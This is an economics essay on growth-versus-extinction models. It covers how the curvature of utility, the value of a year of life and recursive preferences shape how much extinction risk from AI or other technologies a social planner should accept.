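# Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Substitution and the Demand for Safety in Growth-versus-Extinction Models

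## When safety counts as a luxury good

In growth-versus-extinction models, a new technology would make people richer but has some probability of killing everyone. A hypothetical social planner, choosing on behalf of the whole society, decides how much of that risk to accept and how much consumption to give up for protection against it. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the technology is artificial intelligence, but the same set-up fits engineered viruses or nuclear weapons. The models' recommendations depend largely on whether willingness to pay for safety rises faster than income, at the same rate, or more slowly.

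Many of the models imply that demand for safety rises faster than income. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) says that "safety is a luxury", meaning that a richer society will sacrifice a larger share of its consumption to avoid catastrophe. If this is right, a poor society can reasonably take technological gambles that a rich one should refuse. The claim depends on two features of the planner's utility function that are easy to confuse: how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and how much better being alive is than being dead.

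### What a year of life is worth

Flow utility, written u(c), is the well-being a person gets per year from consuming at the rate c. Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with marginal utility (the value of one more dollar of consumption) equal to c^(−γ). The parameter γ measures the curvature of u(c). Doubling consumption halves marginal utility when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

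For most economic questions only marginal utility matters, and adding a constant to u(c) changes no choice. Questions of survival are an exception, because they set being alive against not being alive, and then the level of u(c) counts. Jones follows the usual convention and puts the utility of death at zero. That is harmless in itself (any number would do), but it creates a difficulty when γ exceeds 1. The CRRA term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then negative at every level of consumption. With γ = 2 it equals −1/c, so even a billionaire would be better off dead. The remedy is to add a constant, ū:

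u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ is above 1, the constant ū is also the upper limit of utility, which rises towards ū as consumption grows but never reaches it. Economists call this bounded utility, whereas log utility has no upper limit.

To price a year of life, divide u(c) by marginal utility, which turns units of well-being into dollars, and then by c, which turns dollars into years of consumption:

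v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

Since u′(c)·c equals c^(1−γ), the division gives

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

and in the log case simply v(c) = ū + log c. If utility were a straight line through zero, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth just what a person consumes in it. Curvature pushes v above 1 because the first dollars of consumption, the ones that buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the last dollar, and the last dollar is the unit of account.

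Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. The figure comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a VSL of around $10 million is about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times annual consumption per person of about $40,000. With today's consumption set to 1, matching v = 6 requires ū = 6 under log utility and ū = 7 when γ = 2. In the second case, Americans today already have six-sevenths of the maximum flow utility that consumption could give them.

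### From the value of life to the demand for safety

The link from v to actual spending comes from work on medicine. Americans devoted 5.2 percent of their resources to health care in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000, and in 2007 Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked whether a sensible society would have done the same. In their simplest model a person splits income between consumption and health spending, and lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by u(c). At the best split, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals the elasticity of life expectancy with respect to health spending, multiplied by v(c). (Hall and Jones write the condition with the elasticity of utility, which is 1/v.)

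Suppose that 1 percent more health spending always adds 0.05 percent to life expectancy. With v = 6, a person spends 30 cents on health for every dollar of consumption, or about 23 percent of income. If v rises to 13, the person spends 65 cents, or 39 percent of income. A luxury is ordinarily a good whose share of spending rises with income. Here safety counts as a luxury when v(c) rises with c, which is the corresponding condition on preferences. Whether the spending share then rises too depends partly on technology. Hall and Jones describe a race between the falling marginal utility of consumption and the diminishing returns to health spending. If no amount of spending could extend life past age 100, health spending would stop rising however high v went.

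How fast v changes depends heavily on γ. The table shows the effect of doubling consumption from $40,000, with ū set so that v starts at 6, which makes a year of life initially worth $240,000.

| Curvature γ | Constant ū | v today | v after consumption doubles | Dollar value of a year after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | $480,000 |
| 0.9 | −4 | 6 | 6.3 | $501,000 |
| 1 (log) | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | $535,000 |
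| 2 | 7 | 6 | 13.0 | $1,040,000 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 25.5 | $2,040,000 |

Under log utility, doubling c adds log 2, about 0.7, to v. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so doubling c more than doubles v. Safety is a luxury in both cases, though only weakly under log utility, so utility doesn't need a ceiling for safety to be a luxury.

The last column shows that in every row, people who are twice as rich pay at least twice as many dollars for a year of life. In the top row they pay exactly twice as many, so safety is not a luxury there, because its dollar value only keeps pace with income. Evidence that rich people pay more for safety is often mistaken for evidence that safety is a luxury, but whether it is one depends on how much more they pay.

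Heavy spending on safety does not make it a luxury good. A planner with γ = 0.95 and no constant has a v of 20 at every level of consumption. In the health example above, this planner spends half of all income on protection, however rich the society becomes. The γ = 2 planner spends only 23 percent today but spends a larger share than the first planner once consumption has tripled.

### Why curvature alone is not enough

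If the constant is removed and γ is below 1, the first term of the formula disappears, leaving v = 1/(1−γ), a fixed number. Utility is then zero at zero consumption, so dying is equivalent to living on nothing, and the loss from death grows in proportion to u′(c)·c. Hall and Jones point out that many earlier papers on the value of life had no constant in their utility functions and therefore restricted γ to values between zero and one. Their contribution was to restore the constant, which allows larger values of γ.

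The contribution of the constant shows up in the growth rate of v. When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent, marginal utility falls by γ percent, and c itself rises by 1 percent. Putting these together, v changes by

γ − 1 + 1/v percent.

The 1/v term reflects the gap between life and death. At v = 6, safety is a luxury whenever γ exceeds five-sixths, so the usual threshold of γ = 1 is slightly too strict for small increases in income, though it is right for the long run. With γ = 0.9, for example, v rises from 6 towards 10 but never exceeds 10, while at γ = 1 or above it rises without limit. Martin and Pindyck (2020) note in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that Becker, Philipson and Soares, whose 2005 work valued gains in longevity around the world, used a γ of about 0.8 with a negative constant. By the formula, their v also rises with income but can never exceed 5.

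Safety can also remain an ordinary good when curvature is high and utility has no constant, provided the catastrophe reduces consumption but kills no one. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study disasters that cut everyone's consumption by some fraction, and ask what fraction of consumption society would permanently give up to eliminate the threat. In one of their examples there are two dates, γ is 2, and a disaster will halve consumption at the second date. Society would give up a third of its consumption at both dates to prevent it. If that society were twice as rich, every utility in the sum would be half as large because γ = 2. This holds with and without the disaster, so the factor cancels and society would still give up a third.

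Preferences with this property are homothetic, which means that scaling all consumption levels by the same factor does not change the proportions people choose, and spending shares do not depend on wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore distinguish Martin and Pindyck's framework from their own, noting that it has no wealth effect, so getting richer does not change the fraction people will pay. Costs are also proportional to consumption. Martin and Pindyck express the cost of averting each disaster as a permanent tax on consumption at a given rate, so the same protection costs more dollars in a larger economy.

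When Martin and Pindyck later added deaths to their analysis, they kept the utility function without a constant. To compare the threat of pandemics with that of economic collapse in a common unit, they used the VSL, which they report at between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption, to convert a death into an equivalent fall in consumption. They find that society should give up more than 10 percent of consumption to avert future pandemics. But as long as the multiple stays fixed, a richer society would give up the same percentage. This does not refute the luxury result, because their form of utility rules it out by assumption. The models that do produce it assume the constant, so the disagreement is about whether v actually rises with income.

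### When richer societies stop gambling

The luxury argument passed from hospitals to dangerous inventions with Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*. The simplest version is a "Russian roulette" model of economic growth, which Jones (2013), in the draft of *Life and Growth*, sets out as follows. Each generation lives for one period and may either do research or stop. Research raises consumption by a proportion ḡ with probability 1−π and kills the generation with probability π. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk as long as

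ḡ > [π/(1−π)]·v(c).

Only v(c) varies with consumption in this condition. If research adds 2 percent to consumption and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, it is worth doing while v is below about 20. A society with γ = 2 and v = 6 today stops research when it is three times as rich as now. Under log utility, it stops only when consumption is roughly a million times higher, so the luxury effect is purely technical. With γ = 5/6 and no constant, v stays at 6 and research continues forever, even though it occasionally kills a generation.

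Jones also builds a richer model in which researchers can work on life-saving ideas as well as ordinary ones. In that model, concern for safety slows consumption growth, in his example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but never stops it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an early draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) applied the same formula for v to threats against humanity as a whole and observed that, when γ exceeds 1, v rises with consumption whatever rate the planner uses to discount the future. So even impatient people with no special concern for distant generations become more careful once they are rich enough that another dollar means little to them.

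### Two meanings of curvature

So far γ has measured how fast marginal utility falls. Economists also interpret it in two other ways, and the difference affects what the luxury result is about.

Relative risk aversion is how strongly a person dislikes proportional gambles over her permanent level of consumption. If a coin toss would either double her consumption for life or cut it for life, the more risk averse she is, the smaller the cut she will risk. At γ = 1 she accepts a cut of up to a half, and at γ = 2 only up to a third. The constant ū doesn't affect her choice, because she survives either way.

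The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how readily a person shifts consumption between dates when the reward for waiting changes. A person with a low ψ strongly prefers smooth consumption over time. This preference can be seen in choices that involve no risk. Suppose someone with a perfectly secure income learns that the real interest rate will be one percentage point higher from now on. If her ψ is 1, she spends less now and more later, so that her consumption grows one percentage point faster each year. If her ψ is 0.5, it grows half a point faster.

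Time-separable utility makes a person's answer to the coin toss determine her answer about the interest rate, though there is no obvious reason why it should. In models of this kind, lifetime utility is the sum of u(c) over every date and every possible outcome, weighted by discount factors and probabilities. The same function u(c) therefore determines the value of moving consumption between outcomes and between dates. Moving a dollar from a lucky outcome to an unlucky one helps to the extent that marginal utility is higher in the unlucky one, and moving a dollar from a rich year to a lean year helps for the same reason and at the same rate. Marginal utility is c^(−γ) in both comparisons, so γ must equal 1/ψ. A woman who will risk no more than a third of her consumption on the coin toss must therefore also adjust her consumption growth by half a point when the interest rate changes by one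 point.

People do not seem to follow the rule γ = 1/ψ. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997) asked survey respondents to make hypothetical choices about risk and about consumption over time. Tolerance for risk and willingness to substitute over time were essentially uncorrelated across respondents. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence about the size of either parameter, but if everyone followed the rule, the two should have shown some relation.

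The formula for v(c) does not separate risk aversion from the preference for smooth consumption over time. It contains γ, but its derivation involves only one year, one level of consumption, and no gamble over how much to consume. Raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the planner both more averse to gambles and more attached to smooth consumption. If the planner then rejects a risky technology, either change could be the reason.

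## One curvature parameter in the time-separable models

The main models of AI and extinction are all time-separable, and their recommendations change enormously with γ. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses two small models to study the conditions under which rapid AI progress should continue or stop.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10 percent for each year that it runs, and each of those years carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T. Survivors end up with consumption c = c₀·e^(gT), and the probability that anyone survives is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays at c forever. Expected welfare is then

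e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c),

where N is the size of the population and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future well-being.

One more year of AI brings extra consumption worth g·u′(c)·c and an expected loss of δ·u(c). Population and discounting scale both amounts equally, so neither affects the choice. The planner should stop at the consumption level c* where the two amounts are equal, which is where

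v(c*) = g/δ.

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today. Under log utility, v = 6 + log c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, before the planner stops. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so consumption only has to grow by 57 percent.

| γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
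|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so none of the three planners ever switches the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and the log planner is very sensitive to them. At 1.5 percent, the log planner's 40 years fall to fewer than seven.

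Curvature affects only when the planners stop, not whether they start. Jones adjusts ū so that v equals 6 today for every γ, so all three planners start if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent (10 percent divided by 6).

Income affects who wants to start, and the size of the effect depends on γ. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, while a person who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8 percent. Under log utility their limits are close, at 1.9 and 1.5 percent.

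Consumption in this model jumps once and then stays constant, so the planner has no growing path to evaluate. γ matters only because the planner faces a gamble, risking death to move from one permanent level of consumption to a higher one.

### A single gamble on faster growth

The second model includes time. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time risk, with probability δ, that everyone dies at the moment of adoption.

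The planner adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive at each date. People are born at rate b and die at rate m, so the population grows at b − m, and the planner's effective discount rate is r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets m at 1 percent and ρ − b at 1 percent, which makes r 2 percent. For γ above 1, and with today's consumption and population both set to 1, welfare on a path that grows at rate g is

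U(g) = ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)·(r + (γ−1)g)].

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone enjoyed the maximum flow utility from today onwards. The second is the shortfall from having only finite consumption, and faster growth shrinks it.

Adoption is worthwhile if (1−δ)·U(10%) exceeds U(2%). The extinction-risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest one-time probability of extinction that the planner will accept:

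δ* = 1 − U(2%)/U(10%).

With γ = 2, ū is 7 and the maximum is 7/0.02 = 350. Growth of 2 percent falls 25 short of this maximum, and growth of 10 percent falls 8.3 short. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Jones also calculates cutoffs for a singularity, in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, and for an AI that halves mortality as well.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
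|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points, because a singularity can only remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no maximum, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and assumes a γ above 1 throughout the second model, but someone with independent reasons for log utility (γ = 1) need not share that reaction.

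When mortality stays the same, the singularity cutoff has a simple formula:

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ−1)·v(c₀)] × 1/[1 + (γ−1)·g₀/r],

where g₀ is growth without AI. At γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is the share of maximum flow utility that Americans lack today. The 1/2 enters because ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, in discounted terms. At γ = 3 the product is 1/13 × 1/3. So γ enters twice, once through the value of today's consumption level and once through the value of ordinary growth.

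### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also cuts r from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady flow of well-being worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything. With γ = 2, welfare after adoption rises from 341.7 to 458, and the cutoff becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Faster growth contributes little of this, since the cutoff would still be about 26 percent if AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent.

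Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption is worth less as people approach the maximum flow utility, but an extra year at that maximum is worth as much as the year before, so the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are close together once mortality falls.

The planner's cutoffs can be derived without counting extra people. If a single selfish person discounts her own future at 1 percent a year and faces the same mortality, her lifetime utility has the same formula as the planner's objective, so her cutoffs are the same. This matters because the model keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die, so the planner may accept the risk simply because there will be more people. Jones responds to this concern with a case in which the number of births per year is fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population,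 and a utilitarian planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. This shows that the result doesn't need endless population growth, but the planner is still counting extra people, so the selfish person is a better answer.

Greater patience can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, which gives distant generations much more weight. For a singularity without longer lives, the γ = 2 cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it goes to zero as r does, because the planner is risking an increasingly valuable future for a bounded gain. If the singularity also halves mortality, the cutoff jumps to 91 percent, because the effective discount rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, making a steady flow of well-being eleven times as valuable.

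Jones leaves out two things that would make the planner more cautious. One is the option to spend money on safety or wait until the risk is lower. The other is a particular aversion to extinction. The planner is indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, whereas many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

### Paying to bring the risk down

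Jones's planner can only take the risk or leave it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in their text of December 2024, let the planner pay to reduce it. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that society could consume. The planner allows a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is C = A·x. The hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, is

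h = h̄·A^α·x^β,

where h̄ is a constant. A 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by β percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. The hazard would then fall if a society froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety. Without this assumption, the hazard could fall only if consumption fell, and catastrophe would be unavoidable whatever the planner's preferences. They also assume that β is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

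Flow utility is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ). It equals zero when C is 1, so the model measures consumption in multiples of the death-equivalent level, the permanent consumption level at which living is judged no better than death. Let V be the expected discounted well-being of the whole future, given that humanity has survived so far. If the planner allows 1 percent more consumption, people gain well-being in proportion to C^(1−γ). The hazard also rises by β percent, which costs β·h·V on the same scale. A planner who spends anything on safety balances the two:

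C^(1−γ) = β·h·V.

When society is poor, the left side is larger even if the planner spends nothing on safety. So x stays at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the future becomes more valuable and (for γ above 1) a 1 percent sacrifice hurts less. Eventually safety spending becomes worthwhile, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

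Their simulation uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and growth and discount rates of 2 percent. It begins in 1949, when superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. The simulated hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. The planner spends nothing on safety until the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing, but a small change to the hazard function would remove it without affecting the long run.

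### Why survival needs γ above one

Their theorem says that the probability of surviving forever is positive if γ is above 1 and zero otherwise. Rearranging the planner's condition shows where the threshold comes from:

h = C^(1−γ)/(β·V).

Survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over the entire future is finite, which approaching zero does not guarantee.

Suppose first that γ is above 1. Flow utility then has an upper bound, so V is bounded above by 1/[ρ(γ−1)]. Because β exceeds α, consumption keeps growing exponentially even though the planner gives up an ever larger share of potential consumption. C^(1−γ) therefore shrinks exponentially. Since V levels off, the hazard shrinks at the same rate, and its total over time is finite.

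Under log utility, C^(1−γ) is always 1, so giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers well-being by the same amount however rich society becomes. V still rises, but only with the logarithm of consumption, and so in proportion to time. The hazard therefore falls like 1/t, whose sum over all future years is infinite. With the simulation's other numbers, the hazard approaches 1/t itself, so a civilization that reaches year 1,000 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching year 10,000.

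If γ is below 1, V eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The planner has more to protect, but the utility lost by giving up 1 percent of consumption grows at the same rate. The hazard therefore settles at a constant level above zero, which makes extinction certain eventually.

This threshold is stricter than the one for safety to be a luxury good. Under log utility, safety is a luxury and the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption for it, but v(c) rises too slowly to prevent eventual extinction.

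A γ above 1 does not guarantee good odds of survival either. With the simulation's numbers, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, but at γ = 1.1 it would fall by only about 0.1 percent a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent, those rates imply survival probabilities of roughly 78 and 35 percent. Growth also has to continue. If technology stagnates, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain. At the simulation's values, even technology that grows like the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential, would grow too slowly to avoid catastrophe.

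Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the model to argue that speeding up technology usually makes long-run survival more likely. A ten-year leap in technology today would raise the 65 percent chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of exposure. This gain depends on the danger being what they call state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology. Transition risk, as in both of Jones's models, comes from developing the next technology. Reaching the same dangerous experiments sooner doesn't reduce it.

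Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision gives this distinction a larger role. Its abstract now focuses on the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk, which they find is typically positive and may easily be high. They still count greater willingness to pay for safety as one of two ways growth lowers risk, along with faster technological solutions. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. The risk-minimizing rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

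*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a further version, dated 5 January 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) borrows the distinction between state and transition risk for a model of AI development, and notes that preferences do not determine which effect of slower research is larger. That depends on the hazard functions and on how productive safety research is. So γ can determine how much a planner should give up for safety, but not whether slower research is safer.

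### Higher curvature or a higher value of life?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) has the most extreme cutoffs. It covers transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. In the model, such AI can deliver explosive growth only by taking over society's main decisions. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and at between 5 and 40 percent with one, but after a takeover humanity may die out, either immediately or later. The γ values used are 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the discount rates range from 0.2 to 5 percent.

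In the paper's central case, growth after a takeover is 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ is 1.5. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion both give 0.28.) The planner accepts certain but delayed extinction only if it is at least 196 years away, compared with 42 years under log utility. If the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects the technology at practically any strength of that link.

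In these figures, a modest increase in γ makes a planner almost completely unwilling to gamble, but the value of a year of life also changes with γ. Jones holds that value constant, whereas Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which flow utility is zero, and keep that minimum the same for every γ. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. If people consume $40,000 a year, the minimum is less than a dollar a year. The table shows the implied v for each γ, and how the cutoffs change if v is 6 for every γ.

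| γ | Largest immediate extinction risk accepted | Implied v today | Risk accepted if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 3.2 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 (log) | 45% | 10.8 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

At γ = 1.5, a v of 430 implies that a year of life is worth about $17 million, compared with about $250,000 in the evidence Jones uses. With v = 6, the planner accepts a risk more than fifty times as large. Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but most of the sharp fall in the cutoffs comes from the steep rise in the value of life.

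Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay are less vulnerable, because they use log utility, where the implied v is 10.8. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever. With v = 6 the figure is still about 80 percent. Because consumption in this scenario grows at 30 percent a year, living on an eighth of it is equivalent to being about seven years behind. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But these percentages apply to an explosively growing economy, and are a poor guide to what share of today's much smaller income people should spend.

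The effect of patience also depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. This holds under log utility but not at γ = 1.5, where the risk accepted in their own results drops from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when the discount rate falls from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. That drop agrees with Jones's result for singularities that do not lengthen lives.

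### The separate jobs of γ

Growiec and Prettner warn that their form of utility ties willingness to accept existential risk to willingness to shift consumption over time. For further work, they suggest Epstein–Zin preferences, which allow the two to differ. Breaking Jones's 4.9 percent cutoff into two steps shows more clearly what such preferences would have to separate.

One step is to value a growing path. This can be done without any risk, by finding the constant-consumption equivalent, W, the steady consumption level that is as good as the path. In Jones's second model,

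W = [1 + (γ−1)·g/r]^(1/(γ−1)).

With γ = 2, growth of 2 percent forever is as good as constant consumption at 2 times today's level, and growth of 10 percent forever is as good as 6 times. For a log planner, the multiples are 2.7 and 148. The log planner values fast growth so highly because great wealth later makes up for much leaner early years, which the γ = 2 planner cares more about.

The other step is to value a gamble. The γ = 2 planner chooses between consumption of 2 for certain and a gamble that yields either 6 or death. Flow utility is 6.5 at 2 and 6.83 at 6, so the planner accepts a risk of death of up to 4.9 percent. For the log planner, the certain level is 2.7 and the gamble yields either 148 or death. Flow utility is 7 at 2.7 and 11 at 148, so this planner accepts a risk of up to 36 percent. Jones's cutoffs therefore combine two effects, because raising γ from 1 to 2 shrinks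 the prize and also changes how the planner weighs a given prize against death.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ also determines how much well-being people lose when they sacrifice consumption today. The loss from giving up 1 percent of consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ). If consumption quadruples, that loss stays the same under log utility, halves at γ = 1.5 and falls to a quarter at γ = 2. The planner gives up consumption now to protect consumption later, which is a choice between dates, but the same sacrifice also lowers the chance of death, which is a choice about risk. It is not obvious in advance whether the attitude to timing or the attitude to risk should determine how heavily the sacrifice counts.

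## Recursive preferences when death is a possible outcome

Recursive utility is calculated backwards, one period at a time. The value of being alive today depends on today's consumption and the risk-adjusted value of what comes next. Adjusting for risk and combining the present with the future are separate steps, so risk aversion and intertemporal substitution can each have their own parameter. The best-known version comes from Epstein and Zin (1989) and Weil (1990). It is easy to apply to gambles over consumption, but death is harder to include, and economists who study the value of life disagree about how to do it.

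### Combining dates, then adjusting for risk

*Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) builds models of recursive preferences from an aggregator, which combines consumption today with the future, and a certainty equivalent, which turns an uncertain future into one number. In the Epstein–Zin form, ψ shapes the aggregator and γ the certainty equivalent.

Let V be the value of everything from today onwards, measured in permanent consumption, so that consuming 3 forever has a V of 3. Let F be the value of the future in the same units, and θ the weight on it (about 0.98 if the discount rate is 2 percent a year). Then

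V = [(1−θ)·c^(1−1/ψ) + θ·F^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

This is a kind of average of c and F, and a low ψ pulls it towards the smaller of the two. With equal weights, consumption of 1 today and a future worth 4, V is 2.25 when ψ is 2 and 1.6 when ψ is 0.5. The example contains no risk, so γ has no effect. On any riskless path, V equals W, the constant-consumption equivalent.

If the future is uncertain, γ determines F:

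F = [E(V′^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ)),

where V′ is next period's V and E is the average over possible outcomes. (When ψ or γ equals 1, the corresponding average is geometric.) Suppose a coin toss will make V′ either 2 or 8. At γ = 1 the toss is worth 4 for certain, and at γ = 2 it is worth 3.2. Putting 3.2 into the aggregator in place of 4 gives a V of 1.94 when ψ is 2 and 1.52 when ψ is 0.5. A time-separable model allows only the last of these combinations, γ = 2 with ψ = 0.5.

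That model reappears when γ = 1/ψ. The exponents then match, and raising both sides to the power 1−γ leaves

V^(1−γ) = (1−θ)·c^(1−γ) + θ·E(V′^(1−γ)).

Substituting the same expression for V′, and then for the value in every later period, gives a discounted expected sum of c^(1−γ), which is CRRA utility without the constant ū.

When the parameters are separated, a person with γ above 1/ψ prefers to learn her fate early, even if she can do nothing about it. Suppose γ = 2, ψ = 1, the weights are still equal, and she will consume 1 next period, with the coin toss deciding what follows. The prospect is worth 1.89 if she hears the result next period and 1.79 if she hears it a period later, so she would give up about 5 percent of her consumption for the earlier news. Armstrong and Buescu (2019), in *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment*, find it hard to justify paying for information that one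 cannot act on.

### Giving death a place on the scale

Since V measures everything in permanent consumption, we value death in the same units, at d, the death-equivalent consumption. This is the level at which living is no better than death. Armstrong and Buescu call it the adequacy level.

Time-separable models also have a d, the consumption level at which u(c) = 0, but γ and ū together determine it. With Jones's calibration and consumption of $40,000 today, d is about $100 a year under log utility, $5,700 when γ is 2 and $11,100 when γ is 3. In a recursive model, d can be a separate parameter.

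If people die with probability p and otherwise enjoy a future worth W, the certainty equivalent becomes

F = [(1−p)·W^(1−γ) + p·d^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

or W^(1−p)·d^p when γ is 1. The table shows what a 1 percent risk of death does to a future worth 1 (today's consumption forever) and to one worth 2.

| d | γ | Future worth 1 becomes | Future worth 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
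| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite | 2 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 1/7 | 2 | 0.94 | 1.77 |

When death is treated as zero consumption and γ is below 1, the formula simplifies to F = (1−p)^(1/(1−γ))·W. With γ = 0.5, a 1 percent risk costs 2 percent of consumption at every level of wealth. Preferences are homothetic, so safety is not a luxury. For small risks, the cost is the probability of death multiplied by 1/(1−γ), and this multiple equals v in a time-separable model without a constant. Matching a v of 6 therefore still requires γ = 5/6, but ψ can now take any value.

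If death counts as zero consumption and γ is 1 or more, even a one-in-a-billion risk of death makes F zero, because zero raised to a negative power is infinite. A planner with these preferences would make any sacrifice to eliminate the risk entirely, but could not rank futures in which some risk remains, since all of them have the same value. Consumption today still has value if ψ is above 1, but otherwise the zero value of the future makes the present worthless too.

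**Death equals infinite consumption, γ above 1.** The death term now vanishes for the opposite reason, and a 1 percent chance of dying makes the future 1 percent better. Nobody defends this as a view of death, but models in household finance (the study of saving and investment over a lifetime) use it because it keeps the algebra simple. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the assumption matters even though people in those models cannot alter their chance of dying. If a long life is the bad outcome, a more risk-averse person prepares for it by saving more and buying more annuities, which pay an income until death. She does the reverse, and consumes more while young, if the bad outcome is an early death.

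**In the ordinary case, death is equivalent to some positive consumption level d below W.** If d is one-seventh of today's consumption and γ = 2, the 1 percent risk of death reduces the value of a future worth 1 by 6 percent and a future worth 2 by 12 percent, so richer people give up a larger share for safety. Anyone whose W is below d would still be better off dead.

Homothetic preferences rule out any positive, finite value for d, the consumption level assigned to death. Doubling every consumption level must leave choices unchanged, so d must equal its own double, which is true only of zero and infinity. Armstrong and Buescu object that both values are extreme and that γ determines which one a modeller must use.

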